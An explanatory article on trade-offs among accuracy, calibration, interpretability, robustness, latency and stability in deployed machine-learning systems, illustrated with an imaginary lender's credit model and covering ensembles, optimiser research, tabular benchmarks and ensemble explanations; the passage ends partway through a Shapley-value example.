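# Trade-offs between accuracy, interpretability, resilience and other robustness properties in deployed machine-learning systems

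## The properties of a deployed system and how improving one can harm another

A deployed machine-learning system is a working service built around a model, which is a program that has learned from past examples to predict something about new ones. Banks use such systems to judge loan applications, hospitals to spot patients whose condition is worsening, and shops to recommend products. The people who run these systems want the predictions to be accurate and explainable, the service to respond quickly and stay available, and all of this to continue when outside conditions change. Work on one quality often changes another, sometimes for the worse. Anyone about to alter a live system needs to know which of these side effects they can design away and which they will have to accept.

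### A lender's credit model

The lender in this example and all its figures are imaginary. It offers personal loans online and uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will default within a year. It refuses anyone whose estimate is above 8%.

The model is a small part of the deployed system. A data pipeline collects and cleans the application form, a credit-bureau record and some bank transactions, then turns them into features, the numbers that the model takes as input, such as the ratio of debt to income. *MLHOps* (Khattak, Subasri and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running such systems in hospitals, describes the remaining parts in terms that also apply to lending. A feature store holds the features and supplies them in real time. Serving means hosting the model where other programs can call it. Online serving answers each request as it arrives, as an applicant waiting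 at a screen needs, while batch serving runs on a schedule, such as a nightly rescoring of existing customers. A registry keeps every trained model with its version, and a monitoring component raises an alert when the incoming data drift.

Deployed systems also differ in how they are retrained. At the lowest level of automation that Khattak and colleagues describe, data scientists hand a finished model to engineers, who seldom update it and hardly monitor it. At the next level, the pipeline retrains the model on new data when something triggers it, and at the highest, it also tests and releases changes to its own code. The imaginary lender retrains its model every quarter. As with many deployed systems, there is a delay before anyone can tell whether a prediction was right. The lender has to wait a year to find out for a loan it grants, and it never finds out for an applicant it refuses.

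### The properties and how to measure them

A robustness property, in the broad sense, is any quality that a deployed system must keep under difficult conditions. Eight of these properties matter for the lender.

*Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) defines accuracy in its simplest form as the share of classifications that are correct, which developers measure on data they kept out of training. This is a poor measure for credit, because if 4% of borrowers default, a model that approves everybody is 96% accurate. Lenders therefore tend to use the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

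AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every estimated probability leaves the AUC unchanged, but the lender will then overcharge everyone because the estimates are no longer calibrated. Calibration is the agreement between estimated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 5% of the loans with a 5% estimate should default. To compute the expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, the lender sorts its loans into bins by estimated risk, finds the gap between the average estimate and the actual default rate in each bin, and averages these gaps, weighted by bin size. If 6,000 loans have estimates of 2% and default at 3%, and another 4,000 have estimates of 10% and default at 8%, the error is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 percentage points.

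Interpretability has no agreed measure of this sort. An interpretable model is one whose own structure shows how it reaches each prediction, such as a scorecard that adds up points for income, debts and missed payments. Engineers usually report structural proxies, which are counts taken from the model: the number of features, the number of rules or branches, the depth of its decision trees, and the number of features that act together in one term. These are easy to compute but only loosely related to what the lender cares about, which is whether a loan officer can follow a decision. A scorecard with twelve obscure features may be harder to follow than one with thirty plain ones. A more direct test is to have people predict what the model will do with a given applicant and count how often they are right. The alternative to an interpretable model is a post hoc explanation, an account of a prediction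 that a separate method computes after training. It doesn't change the model or its accuracy, but as Sanderson and colleagues point out, it may not reflect what the model actually did.

Performance under distribution shift is how well the model does on data that differ from its training data. For example, the lender might start advertising to students, which changes the mix of applicants, or a recession might make people with the same records default more often. The second case is concept drift, a change over time in the relation between inputs and the correct output. The usual measure in either case is the AUC on held-out loans from the training period minus the AUC on loans from a later period or another group.

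Adversarial robustness is accuracy on inputs that somebody has deliberately altered to cause errors. The lender's model receives such inputs when applicants borrow from a friend for a week to raise their bank balance, or try several stated incomes until one is accepted. To measure adversarial robustness, a tester sets what an attacker may change and by how much, then counts how many correct refusals remain refusals under the best attack within those limits. The result depends heavily on the limits, since a model may stay accurate under small changes to income but make many errors once the attacker can also alter the account history.

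The next two properties belong to the service rather than the model. Resilience is the service's ability to keep working, or to recover, when a part fails. Operators measure it by recovery time and by availability, the share of time the service is up. An availability of 99.9% still allows almost nine hours of outage a year. Latency is the time between a request and its answer. Teams usually report a high percentile because the average can be 50 milliseconds even when one applicant in a hundred waits three seconds.

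Stability across updates is the property that people forget. Suppose the old model was right on 9,000 of 10,000 past loan applications and its replacement is right on 9,100. The gain of 100 could consist of 400 cases that only the new model gets right and 300 that only the old model got right. Those 300 are called negative flips, and the negative flip rate is 3%. Customers and loan officers notice them, even though accuracy has gone up.

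### What "robustness" means

Robustness has a narrow sense and a broad one. The narrow sense covers how a model behaves when its inputs change, whether by attack or by chance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, gives a much broader official definition, which is an AI system's capacity to keep performing as well as before "under any circumstances". These circumstances may include hardware failure, according to a note to the definition.

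According to the software-quality site arc42, software engineers typically use "performance" to mean speed and efficiency, while AI researchers use it to mean how well a system does its task. The standard ISO/IEC 25059 avoids this ambiguity by using the term "functional correctness", and it classifies robustness as part of reliability (ISO/IEC, 2023). *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (Chouliaras, Kiełczewski and colleagues, 2023), which presents a quality model developed at the travel company Booking.com, defines robustness broadly as tolerance to degradation under changing or adverse events.

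*Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production* (Bayram and Ahmed, 2024), a survey of how organisations keep live models working, distinguishes robustness from resilience more clearly than the ISO/IEC note does. In the survey's terms, a robust system keeps predicting well when its inputs are noisy, shifted or adversarial, while a resilient pipeline keeps running or recovers after a hardware fault or software bug. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. The lender needs a better model if the credit bureau's records become less informative, but a fallback if the bureau's server goes down.

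In *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, and that any claim about it has to name what should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances it should withstand ("robustness to what"). They criticize the EU's AI Act, whose Article 15 calls for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems but gives no metrics or thresholds. For the lender, "the model is robust" is too vague to check, but a colleague could test the claim that "AUC falls by less than 0.02 on applicants from regions outside the training data".

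### Ensembles

One of the most common ways to raise accuracy is to combine several models. The combined predictor is an ensemble, and the models in it are its base models. There are five standard ways to build an ensemble.

Bagging trains each base model on its own random resample of the training data and averages their predictions, which partly cancels out errors specific to any one sample. The best-known example is the random forest, a large collection of decision trees.

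Boosting trains base models one after another, usually small trees, with each new model correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It then adds up the outputs of all the models, often hundreds, to make the final prediction.

Stacking trains another model that takes the base models' predictions as inputs and learns how much weight to give each. This model needs predictions on data that the base models did not train on. Otherwise, it will give too much weight to whichever base model memorised the most training data.

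Weighted averaging is simpler. The team gives each base model's estimate a fixed weight, which it chooses by trying values on held-out data. Equal weights are often hard to improve on.

In hard voting, each base model votes for a class and the majority wins, so the result ignores each model's confidence. Suppose three models estimate an applicant's risk at 7%, 7% and 30%, and applicants above 8% are refused. Hard voting approves the applicant by two votes to one, but averaging the estimates gives almost 15%, which leads to refusal.

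### The Pareto frontier

Suppose the lender has built four candidates and measured two properties of each.

| Option | AUC | Latency (99th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 0.76 | 5 ms |
| Boosted trees | 0.79 | 20 ms |
| Neural network | 0.78 | 60 ms |
| Stack of twelve models | 0.80 | 180 ms |

The boosted trees beat the neural network on both properties, so neither property is a reason to choose the neural network. Switching between any two of the other three models improves one property and worsens the other. These three form the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which any alternative that is better on one property is worse on another.

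The frontier narrows the lender's choice to three options. To pick one, the lender has to decide how many milliseconds a gain of 0.01 in AUC is worth, and the answer depends on the application. For this reason, Chouliaras and colleagues let each organisation set its own weights for the qualities in their model. They suggest, for instance, that systems open to the outside should be hard to attack even if that makes them less accurate.

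A frontier depends on which properties are compared. If the comparison included how much each model loses in a recession, and the neural network lost the least, it would return to the frontier. The frontier also depends on which candidates have been built. A fifth candidate with an AUC of 0.80 and a latency of 15 milliseconds would push both the boosted trees and the stack off the frontier, and would show that the apparent conflict between AUC and latency came from the limited set of candidates.

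### Three causes of conflict

It therefore helps to identify where a conflict comes from, because the three possible causes call for different responses.

Sometimes the data make the conflict unavoidable. Suppose hotel workers with a certain credit record default at 3% in normal years and 12% in a recession, and the model's inputs don't indicate which kind of year it is. The model must give all of them the same estimate. An estimate of 3% is well calibrated in normal years but much too low in a recession. An estimate of 12% has the opposite problem, and 7% is wrong in both. No algorithm can avoid this strict trade-off, because the same input has two different correct answers. The only solution is to change the data, perhaps by adding the current unemployment rate as a feature.

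More often the chosen method causes the conflict. If the lender combines its models by hard voting, it may gain accuracy but lose the probabilities it needs to set interest rates. Averaging the models' probabilities would keep them available, though the lender should still check their calibration. Sanderson and colleagues similarly say that accuracy and explainability are not necessarily mutually exclusive.

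A fixed budget can also force a choice between improving one property and improving another. The lender's three engineers can spend the quarter either building a fallback for the credit bureau or tuning the stack of twelve models. With six engineers, the lender could do both. Limits on computing time and latency force similar choices.

Only the conflict that comes from the data is a strict trade-off. Teams do face the other two in practice, but a better method or more money would remove them. Some pairs of properties do not conflict at all. Sanderson and colleagues, who catalogue ten interactions between qualities of AI systems, judge that accuracy and resistance to wrong labels in the training data probably help each other, while the link between accuracy and adversarial robustness depends on circumstances.

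### How much anyone knows about side effects in production

Bayram and Ahmed write that many studies have reported side effects between robustness properties, but that nobody has properly investigated these effects in production systems. In their example, a team that raises accuracy with a complex ensemble of models might sacrifice interpretability and struggle to understand the system's decisions. Their survey also mentions that the extra checks in a robust system can raise latency, and that its added complexity can make it harder to maintain.

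The example is plausible, but they cite no study for it. They support their statement about "many studies" with two references, neither of which focuses on the trade-off between ensembling and interpretability. A 2017 paper by Lu, Cheung and Tang is about learning from drifting data in which some classes are rare. *Improving Generalization Performance by Switching from Adam to SGD* (Keskar and Socher, 2017) is about the choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights during training, well before deployment.

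The two optimisers in the title differ in how they set the size of each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) works out the gradient g, the direction in which the error rises fastest on a small batch of examples, and moves every weight w against it at one common rate α:

w ← w − α·g

Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of its square, and gives every weight its own step size (leaving aside a correction for the first steps):

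w ← w − α·m / (√v + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Adam typically makes fast progress early in training and needs little tuning. The worry was that the networks it produces generalise less well, meaning they do worse on unseen data.

Keskar and Socher's main example was DenseNet, an image-recognition network, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Adam improved faster at first but stalled at about 7% test error, while SGD reached about 5%. Keeping Adam's steps at least as large as SGD's lowered its error to about 6%, while capping them from above had no noticeable effect, which suggests Adam's steps were becoming too small. Switching from Adam to SGD after 10 epochs (passes through the training data) gave a learning curve much like SGD's, but switching after 80 left the error at about 6.5%.

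They then automated the switch from Adam to SGD. At each step, their method, SWATS, estimates the SGD learning rate that would match Adam's latest step, and it switches once that estimate stabilises. On the image tasks, Adam alone generalised worse than SGD, and switching closed the gap on most of them. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, test accuracy dropped from 80% to 52% right after the switch, before recovering and passing Adam's best. On the four language-modelling tasks, Adam beat SGD in both speed and final quality, so the two goals did not conflict.

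If the lender used a neural network, the conflict would matter because quick training helps it respond to drift and generalisation is accuracy on next month's applicants. Later research suggests that the data, one of the three possible causes, is not responsible. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) starts by showing that Adam contains SGD with momentum (a version that averages recent gradients) as a limiting case. When ε is very large compared with √v, the denominator in Adam's formula is practically ε for every weight. The step becomes (α/ε)·m, which is SGD with momentum at the learning rate α/ε. With enough tuning, Adam should therefore never do worse than SGD with momentum.

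That would be of little use if nobody could find the right settings, so they tested whether tuning could find them. They repeated an experiment by Wilson and colleagues that had helped prompt Keskar and Socher's work. Tuning only the initial learning rate reproduced Adam's worse test error, but when they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimisers they compared reached nearly the same error. The best value of ε varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks, so a default setting can be very far from the right one.

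Choi and colleagues did not rerun the DenseNet experiment, where Keskar and Socher report that adjusting the learning-rate schedule did not help. But in their main comparisons, Keskar and Socher tuned only the learning rate and kept Adam's other settings fixed. (Choi and colleagues list the paper among those that give no value for ε, but its printed algorithm gives 10⁻⁹.) Fuller tuning would probably have shrunk the gap. Wang and Wiens (2020) propose *AdaSGD*, a form of SGD that adapts a single learning rate for all weights. On several datasets it combined the benefits of Adam and SGD without switching between them.

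So the conflict seems to come from the method used, and partly from how much computing time is available for tuning. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, a 2019 comparison of optimisers, found that a team with little computing time for tuning does well to adjust only Adam's learning rate. SGD gives the best result in some cases, but its best settings are tedious to find, and Adam often comes very close.

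The most recent evidence adds another factor, batch size, which is the number of examples used in each training step. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, trained networks on text, images, genomes and graphs, and retuned learning rate and momentum at each batch size. No single factor explained which optimiser did better. In their experiments the advantage moved from SGD to Adam as batches grew. This switch came at much larger batches for images than for the other data, which fits the split that Keskar and Socher saw between images and language. They mainly measured error on the training data, so the result does not settle which optimiser generalises better. Still, a lender that picks its optimiser at one batch size and later moves to bigger batches to shorten retraining should run the comparison again.

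## Deciding whether to combine models: the gain in accuracy and the cost of running them

An ensemble can be more accurate than the models in it because their errors partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on how different they are. A little algebra shows how many models are worth combining.

### Why averaging helps

Suppose three of the lender's models predict how many months a borrower will take to repay a loan. They predict 20, 23 and 29 months, and the borrower takes 22. The errors are −2, 1 and 7 months, so the squared errors are 4, 1 and 49, with a mean of 18. The average of the three predictions is 24 months, which is off by 2, for a squared error of 4. The difference between 18 and 4 is 14, which is also the mean squared distance of the predictions from their own average. They lie −4, −1 and 5 months from it, and the mean of 16, 1 and 25 is 14.

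Krogh and Vedelsby gave the general rule in a 1994 paper on neural network ensembles. Write fᵢ for the prediction of model i, f̄ for the average prediction and y for the true value. Each model's error splits into two parts:

fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term, 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − y). The cross term disappears when we average over the models, because distances from an average always sum to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

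(f̄ − y)² = mean of (fᵢ − y)² − mean of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The squared error of the average equals the mean squared error of the members minus the spread of their predictions. The spread is never negative, so the average's squared error never exceeds that mean. The average can still be worse than the best member, as in the example, where the model that predicted 23 months was off by only 1. If all the models agree, combining them does not improve accuracy.

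*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same identity holds for predicted probabilities when the measure is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability. No such guarantee exists for the share of correct decisions. For example, averaging led the lender to refuse the applicant whose risk three models estimated at 7%, 7% and 30%. If that applicant would have repaid, two of the three models were right and the ensemble was wrong.

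The decomposition applies to predictions that the models have already made. To estimate in advance how many models to combine, assume that each of k models has errors with mean zero and variance σ², and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are k variances of σ² and k(k−1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by k to get the average divides its variance by k²:

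variance of the average = [kσ² + k(k−1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/k)

Adding models shrinks only the second term. If ρ is 0.6, combining five models leaves 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 68% of a single model's variance, and adding more cannot reduce it below 60%.

| Models combined | Variance left, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 20% | 68% | 92% |
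| 10 | 10% | 64% | 91% |
| 50 | 2% | 61% | 90% |

When ρ is 0.6, adding a second model removes 20 percentage points of variance, the next three together remove 12, and the next 45 together remove about 7. But the cost of running the models rises roughly in proportion to their number.

The formula assumes that the models are equally good. If the second model's errors have twice the standard deviation of the first's, still with a correlation of 0.6, the errors of an equal-weight average have (1 + 4 + 2.4)/4 = 1.85 times the variance of the first model's errors, and the lender would do better to leave the second model out. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the models share. If every model was trained only on data from years without a recession, they will all underestimate defaults in the next one.

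### How much combining gained on 51 datasets

The best recent evidence for data like the lender's comes from *TabArena*, a benchmark by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) for predictions from tables of data. They selected 51 datasets, out of 1,053 from earlier benchmarks, that came from real prediction tasks and met their quality standards. They then trained about 25 million models of 16 kinds on these datasets.

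The models are ranked by Elo, a rating system from chess. Each pair of models is compared on every dataset, and the one with the lower error wins. A model rated 400 points above another is expected to win about ten times for every loss. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1000.

For most kinds of model, the team tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives. The "tuned" version uses the settings that did best on validation data. The "tuned and ensembled" version is a weighted combination of models with different settings. The table gives ratings and the median time to predict 1,000 rows for some of the strongest models. LightGBM and CatBoost are programs that build boosted trees, RealMLP is a neural network for tabular data, and TabM is a neural network that imitates an ensemble internally.

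| Model | Elo, tuned | Elo, tuned and ensembled | Seconds per 1,000 rows, tuned | Seconds, tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1349 | 1569 | 0.49 | 10.26 |
| TabM | 1455 | 1552 | 0.17 | 1.47 |
| LightGBM | 1450 | 1532 | 0.33 | 2.64 |
| CatBoost | 1475 | 1489 | 0.08 | 0.65 |

Ensembling raises RealMLP's rating by 220 points, so the ensembled version should beat the tuned one on about 78% of datasets, but it takes 21 times as long to predict. LightGBM gains 82 points, for an expected win rate of about 62%, and takes eight times as long. CatBoost also takes eight times as long but gains only 14 points, which is well within the uncertainty of roughly 25 points either way on each rating.

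These figures understate the gain from averaging, because most of the tuned versions are already ensembles. For each choice of settings, the team split the training data into eight parts, trained eight models that each left out a different part, and averaged their predictions. The table therefore shows the further gain from combining different settings after eight models have already been averaged. By the variance formula, this further gain should be smaller than the gain from the first averaging.

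Ensembling requires no extra training, since tuning has already produced all the models that the ensemble draws on, but it adds computation to the prediction for every applicant. At the accurate end of the 2025 results, only four options were on the Pareto frontier of rating against prediction time: CatBoost tuned, CatBoost ensembled, TabM ensembled and RealMLP ensembled. (TabM ran on a GPU and the other models in the table on CPUs, so its times are not strictly comparable.) Moving from tuned CatBoost to ensembled RealMLP raises the rating by 94 points and makes prediction about 130 times slower.

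A drawback of Elo is that it ignores the size of a win. Four of the 51 datasets are about credit, and Erickson and colleagues' results on these show that the wins can be small. Each cell gives the AUC of the tuned version, then of the ensembled one.

| Dataset | Rows | RealMLP | LightGBM | CatBoost | Standard deviation across test folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| credit-g | 1,000 | 0.784, 0.791 | 0.792, 0.796 | 0.795, 0.795 | about 0.02 |
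| heloc | 10,459 | 0.798, 0.800 | 0.799, 0.799 | 0.798, 0.798 | about 0.005 |
| credit_card_clients_default | 30,000 | 0.785, 0.786 | 0.785, 0.785 | 0.785, 0.785 | about 0.004 |
| GiveMeSomeCredit | 150,000 | 0.866, 0.866 | 0.866, 0.867 | 0.867, 0.867 | 0.002 |

The largest gain is 0.007, and every gain is within the spread across test folds. That spread is only a rough guide to whether a gain is real, because both versions are tested on the same folds and an unusually hard fold lowers both scores. Even so, a lender with data like these will probably gain little from combining models of one kind that differ only in their settings.

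Ensembling helped more on other datasets. When the task was to predict a physical property of proteins from about 46,000 examples, it cut RealMLP's error by 5%, several times the spread across folds. In a few cases it made predictions worse. The score of ModernNCA, a neural network that predicts from similar past cases, fell from 0.783 to 0.775 on credit-g and from 0.763 to 0.734 on a set of 2,584 records of seismic activity in mines. This is probably because, with so few rows, some of the 200 alternatives do well on the validation data by luck, and the ensemble gives them weight.

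In a simulation, an ensemble drawn from all the models in the benchmark did better than any single kind of model, even when models of that kind were ensembled. The highest-rated models didn't always get the largest weights.

### Foundation models for tables

The leaderboard has changed a lot since 2025, mainly because of tabular foundation models. These are large neural networks pretrained on a huge number of datasets, often synthetic ones. The lender would give such a model its past loans along with the new application, and the model would predict the outcome without further training. In the 2025 results, the best of them, TabPFNv2, led by a wide margin on small datasets but could not handle more than 10,000 training rows.

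By June 2026, foundation models held the top four places among single models on the TabArena leaderboard, according to the copy in Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*. First place overall still went to an ensemble, which AutoGluon, a program that trains and combines many kinds of model, had built in four hours. In *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)*, mindfulmodeler (2026) also found only AutoGluon ahead of the best foundation model, but called AutoGluon expensive. The same overview cautions that researchers from the lab behind TabPFN help run TabArena, and that an independent evaluation would be better.

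Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark*, an outside test, had similar results. It compared 13 models on 19 datasets, with results updated in October 2026. The best boosted-tree program, LightGBM, had a rating of 673, while the nine foundation models ranged from 803 to 1503. The test did not include ensembles like AutoGluon's, so it does not show how much combining models would still add.

A lender considering combining its boosted trees with other models should therefore try a single foundation model first. Replacing the trees may improve accuracy more than adding to them, but the lender should test this on its own loans. The 2025 study used only datasets that could fairly be split at random, whereas a credit model has to use last year's applicants to predict whether next year's will repay. TabArena now also has leaderboards for data where a random split would be misleading.

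### Models that make the same mistakes

The lender could also spend its computing budget on one larger model. Abe and colleagues tested this alternative to a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several copies of the same neural network trained from different random starting points. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of four image-recognition networks and a single wider network both had a Brier score of 0.084. Both scored 0.210 on a newer test set, which other researchers had collected to match the original but on which networks tend to do worse.

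The ensemble and the large network also helped with the same pictures. For each picture, the team measured how much each improved on one small network. The correlation between these improvements was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the newer one, about as high as between two ensembles of equal quality.

Among single networks, accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on shifted data quite closely, and Abe and colleagues found the same relationship in deep ensembles. Ensembles, which have a reputation for coping well with distribution shift, did better on shifted data than their members, but only by as much as their higher accuracy on familiar data would predict. This was also true of ensembles that mixed different network designs.

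This is good evidence against choosing a deep ensemble for robustness alone. It is weaker evidence about running costs, because the team matched the ensemble and the large network on accuracy and not on computing time. They also point out that it can be hard to train a single network that matches an ensemble, and that their results may not apply to random forests or boosted trees.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether buying language models from different suppliers is a reliable way to get different errors. They took the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to the questions that both got wrong.

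On the first leaderboard, the models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Two models from different companies with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time.

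These percentages matter directly for a majority vote. Suppose three models read a payslip and two of them misread the employer's name. If both make the same mistake, the wrong name wins, but if their mistakes differ, the vote is split and the lender can send the case to a person. The percentages can't be used as values of ρ in the variance formula, because they leave out how often two models fail on the same question.

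Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs, in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. Part of this overlap is legitimate, because good models should rank the same weak applicants low. Still, the result shows that rankings by models from several suppliers can be far from independent.

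### Who benefits from the gain

A rise in average accuracy can also be uneven across groups. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, trained 1,000 networks of five designs on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays. They formed ensembles of ten and compared each ensemble with the average of its members on 15 tasks. A task might be to classify a face as under or over 40, with men and women as the groups compared.

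One of the study's fairness measures is the gap between groups in how often the model gives the positive answer. Another is the gap in how often it does so when that answer is correct, which for a lender would be the approval rate among applicants who would repay. On the age task, ensembling raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points but widened the first gap by 2.2 points and the second by 1.7. The ensemble recognised more of the true positives among men but no more among women. The largest change came from adding the second network.

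The effect did not appear in every case. When the ensemble classified gender and the groups compared were younger and older people, accuracy rose by 1.4 points and the second gap narrowed by 0.7. On the X-rays, the ensemble raised AUC by only 0.005 and changed fairness little. The gaps tended to change most where the individual networks were already unfair.

The benefits are uneven because, by the same reasoning as Krogh and Vedelsby's decomposition, a group gains from averaging to the extent that the ensemble's members disagree in their predictions for it. Schweighofer and colleagues found that this disagreement differed greatly between groups on the tasks where benefits were uneven, and only slightly elsewhere. They then produced the effect deliberately, using pictures of shirts and T-shirts. Each input for one group showed two different pictures of the same kind of garment, which gave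 the networks different things to learn from. Each input for the other group showed one picture twice. Ensembling improved the results for the first group and made no significant difference for the second.

To correct the imbalance, they recommend Hardt post-processing, which keeps the ensemble's probabilities but sets a separate decision threshold for each group. On the age task, this brought the ensemble's unfairness back to the level of an average single network with no loss of accuracy. Under a stricter limit of 5 percentage points on the gap, the ensemble kept its accuracy while the single networks lost some, because the ensembles were better calibrated and moving a threshold had a more predictable effect. Giving the networks unequal weights worked less well.

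All of these tasks involved images, so the effects in credit may be larger or smaller. Discrimination law may also forbid a lender from using different thresholds for men and women, since this remedy treats applicants with the same estimated risk differently because of their sex. But a lender that may lawfully use the group data can still measure the gain from an ensemble separately for each group before releasing it.

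### The Netflix Prize

The best-known case of a company declining to use an ensemble is the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its members' film ratings, from one to five stars, with an error at least 10% lower than that of its own system, Cinematch. According to *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, an account by a later competitor, teams improved on Cinematch by more than 8.5% within 18 months. Reaching 10% took until 2009, when the winning team did it by blending hundreds of models.

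Netflix used part of the competition's result, though people often say it used none. In a 2012 blog post quoted in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million*, the company said it had adopted two algorithms from the competition. A simple weighted blend of the two had an error of 0.88 stars. Netflix had to modify them before release because they could handle only 100 million ratings, while it had more than 5 billion, and they could not adapt as members added new ones. Both were still part of the recommendation system in 2012.

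Netflix also tested some of the methods from the final ensemble on past data. It concluded that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" of putting them into production (quoted in FlowingData, 2012). Netflix was also moving from mailing DVDs to streaming, and predicting star ratings had become a smaller part of choosing what to show people.

The company got much of the benefit from two models and judged that the hundreds of others weren't worth the effort. That decision depended on its own costs, and large ensembles may be worthwhile elsewhere. A gain in accuracy too small to matter for film recommendations might be valuable to a lender if it prevents enough defaults.

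### A test to run before adding models

A team can decide how many models to combine by adding them one at a time. It should first try a foundation model and a larger version of its current model, then start with the best single model it can get. At each step, it adds the remaining model that most raises the AUC on a validation set, then measures the new combination on a separate test set of the most recent loans with known outcomes. Using the same set for both would favor models that did well on it by chance, as probably happened with ModernNCA.

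The team then plots AUC against the resources needed to run the models. Prediction time is the easiest of these to measure, but every model also needs monitoring and retraining, and can contribute to slow responses and outages.

To know whether a gain is real, the team needs to estimate the noise. Suppose the imaginary lender has a test set of 100,000 loans, of which 4,000 defaulted. The standard error of a single AUC near 0.79 is then about 0.004. Smaller gains may still be detectable, because the old and new combinations score the same loans and much of the noise cancels out in the difference. The lender can measure the remaining noise with a bootstrap. It draws 100,000 loans at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and computes the difference in AUC between the two combinations. After doing this 1,000 times, it takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

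The results might look like this, if the models run one after another:

| Combination | AUC | Gain over the row above (95% interval) | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.790 | – | 20 ms |
| Boosted trees and neural network | 0.796 | 0.006 (0.003 to 0.009) | 80 ms |
| Boosted trees, neural network and scorecard | 0.797 | 0.001 (−0.001 to 0.003) | 85 ms |

The neural network was not worth choosing on its own, but it is worth adding to the trees because its errors differ from theirs. The interval for the gain from adding the scorecard includes zero, so the lender combines only these two models. If 80 milliseconds is too slow, the lender can use the trees alone or try distillation, which trains one model to imitate the pair.

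Several gains can each fall within the noise and still add up to a real improvement, so the lender should also compare its two models directly with the full stack of twelve, which has an AUC of 0.80 and takes 180 milliseconds. If the interval for the difference in AUC excludes zero, the lender has to decide whether the extra 0.004 is worth another 100 milliseconds per application and ten more models to maintain.

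## Explaining the decisions of an ensemble

When a lender refuses an applicant, the applicant may want to know why, and the law often entitles them to an explanation. Combining models makes that explanation harder to find.

### From one path to three

Suppose the lender decides with one small tree. The tree checks whether the applicant's debts exceed 40% of income, then whether they missed a payment in the past year, and refuses anyone for whom both are true. The path through the tree explains a refusal by showing that the applicant had high debts and a missed payment.

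Now suppose that three trees vote, and two votes are enough to refuse.

- Tree 1 votes to refuse if debts are high and there is a missed payment.
- Tree 2 votes to refuse if debts are high and the applicant has been in their job for less than a year.
- Tree 3 votes to refuse if there is a missed payment or a job of less than a year.

An applicant with all three problems gets three votes for refusal, each by a different path. Tree 3 stops at the missed payment, but the ensemble would never refuse anyone for a missed payment alone. Checking all eight combinations of the three features shows that the ensemble refuses people who have high debts and at least one of the other two problems. No single tree contains that rule. With 30 yes/no features, there would be over a billion combinations to check.

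### What people ask for

One possible explanation is a sufficient set of features, whose values guarantee the decision whatever the values of the others. For this applicant, high debts and the missed payment form a sufficient set, but so do high debts and the new job, so the lender could truthfully give either pair as the reason. The guarantee has to hold for every possible applicant who shares those features, including very unlikely ones. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) mentions the common criticism that this requirement can make sufficient sets too large to be informative.

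Applicants may care more about the smallest change that would alter the decision, which here is reducing the debts. Fixing only the missed payment or the short job tenure would not change the decision, because the other problem would remain.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for an outcome among all the features. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and the others vary. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

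φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is how much the average output changes once feature i is known as well. The first is a weight. If the features become known in a random order, it is the probability that exactly those in S come before i.

Suppose each problem affects half of all applicants, independently of the others. The ensemble then refuses 3/8 of them. The value for high debts comes from four comparisons:

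| Already known | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after adding high debts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Missed payment | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 |
| New job | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Both | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |

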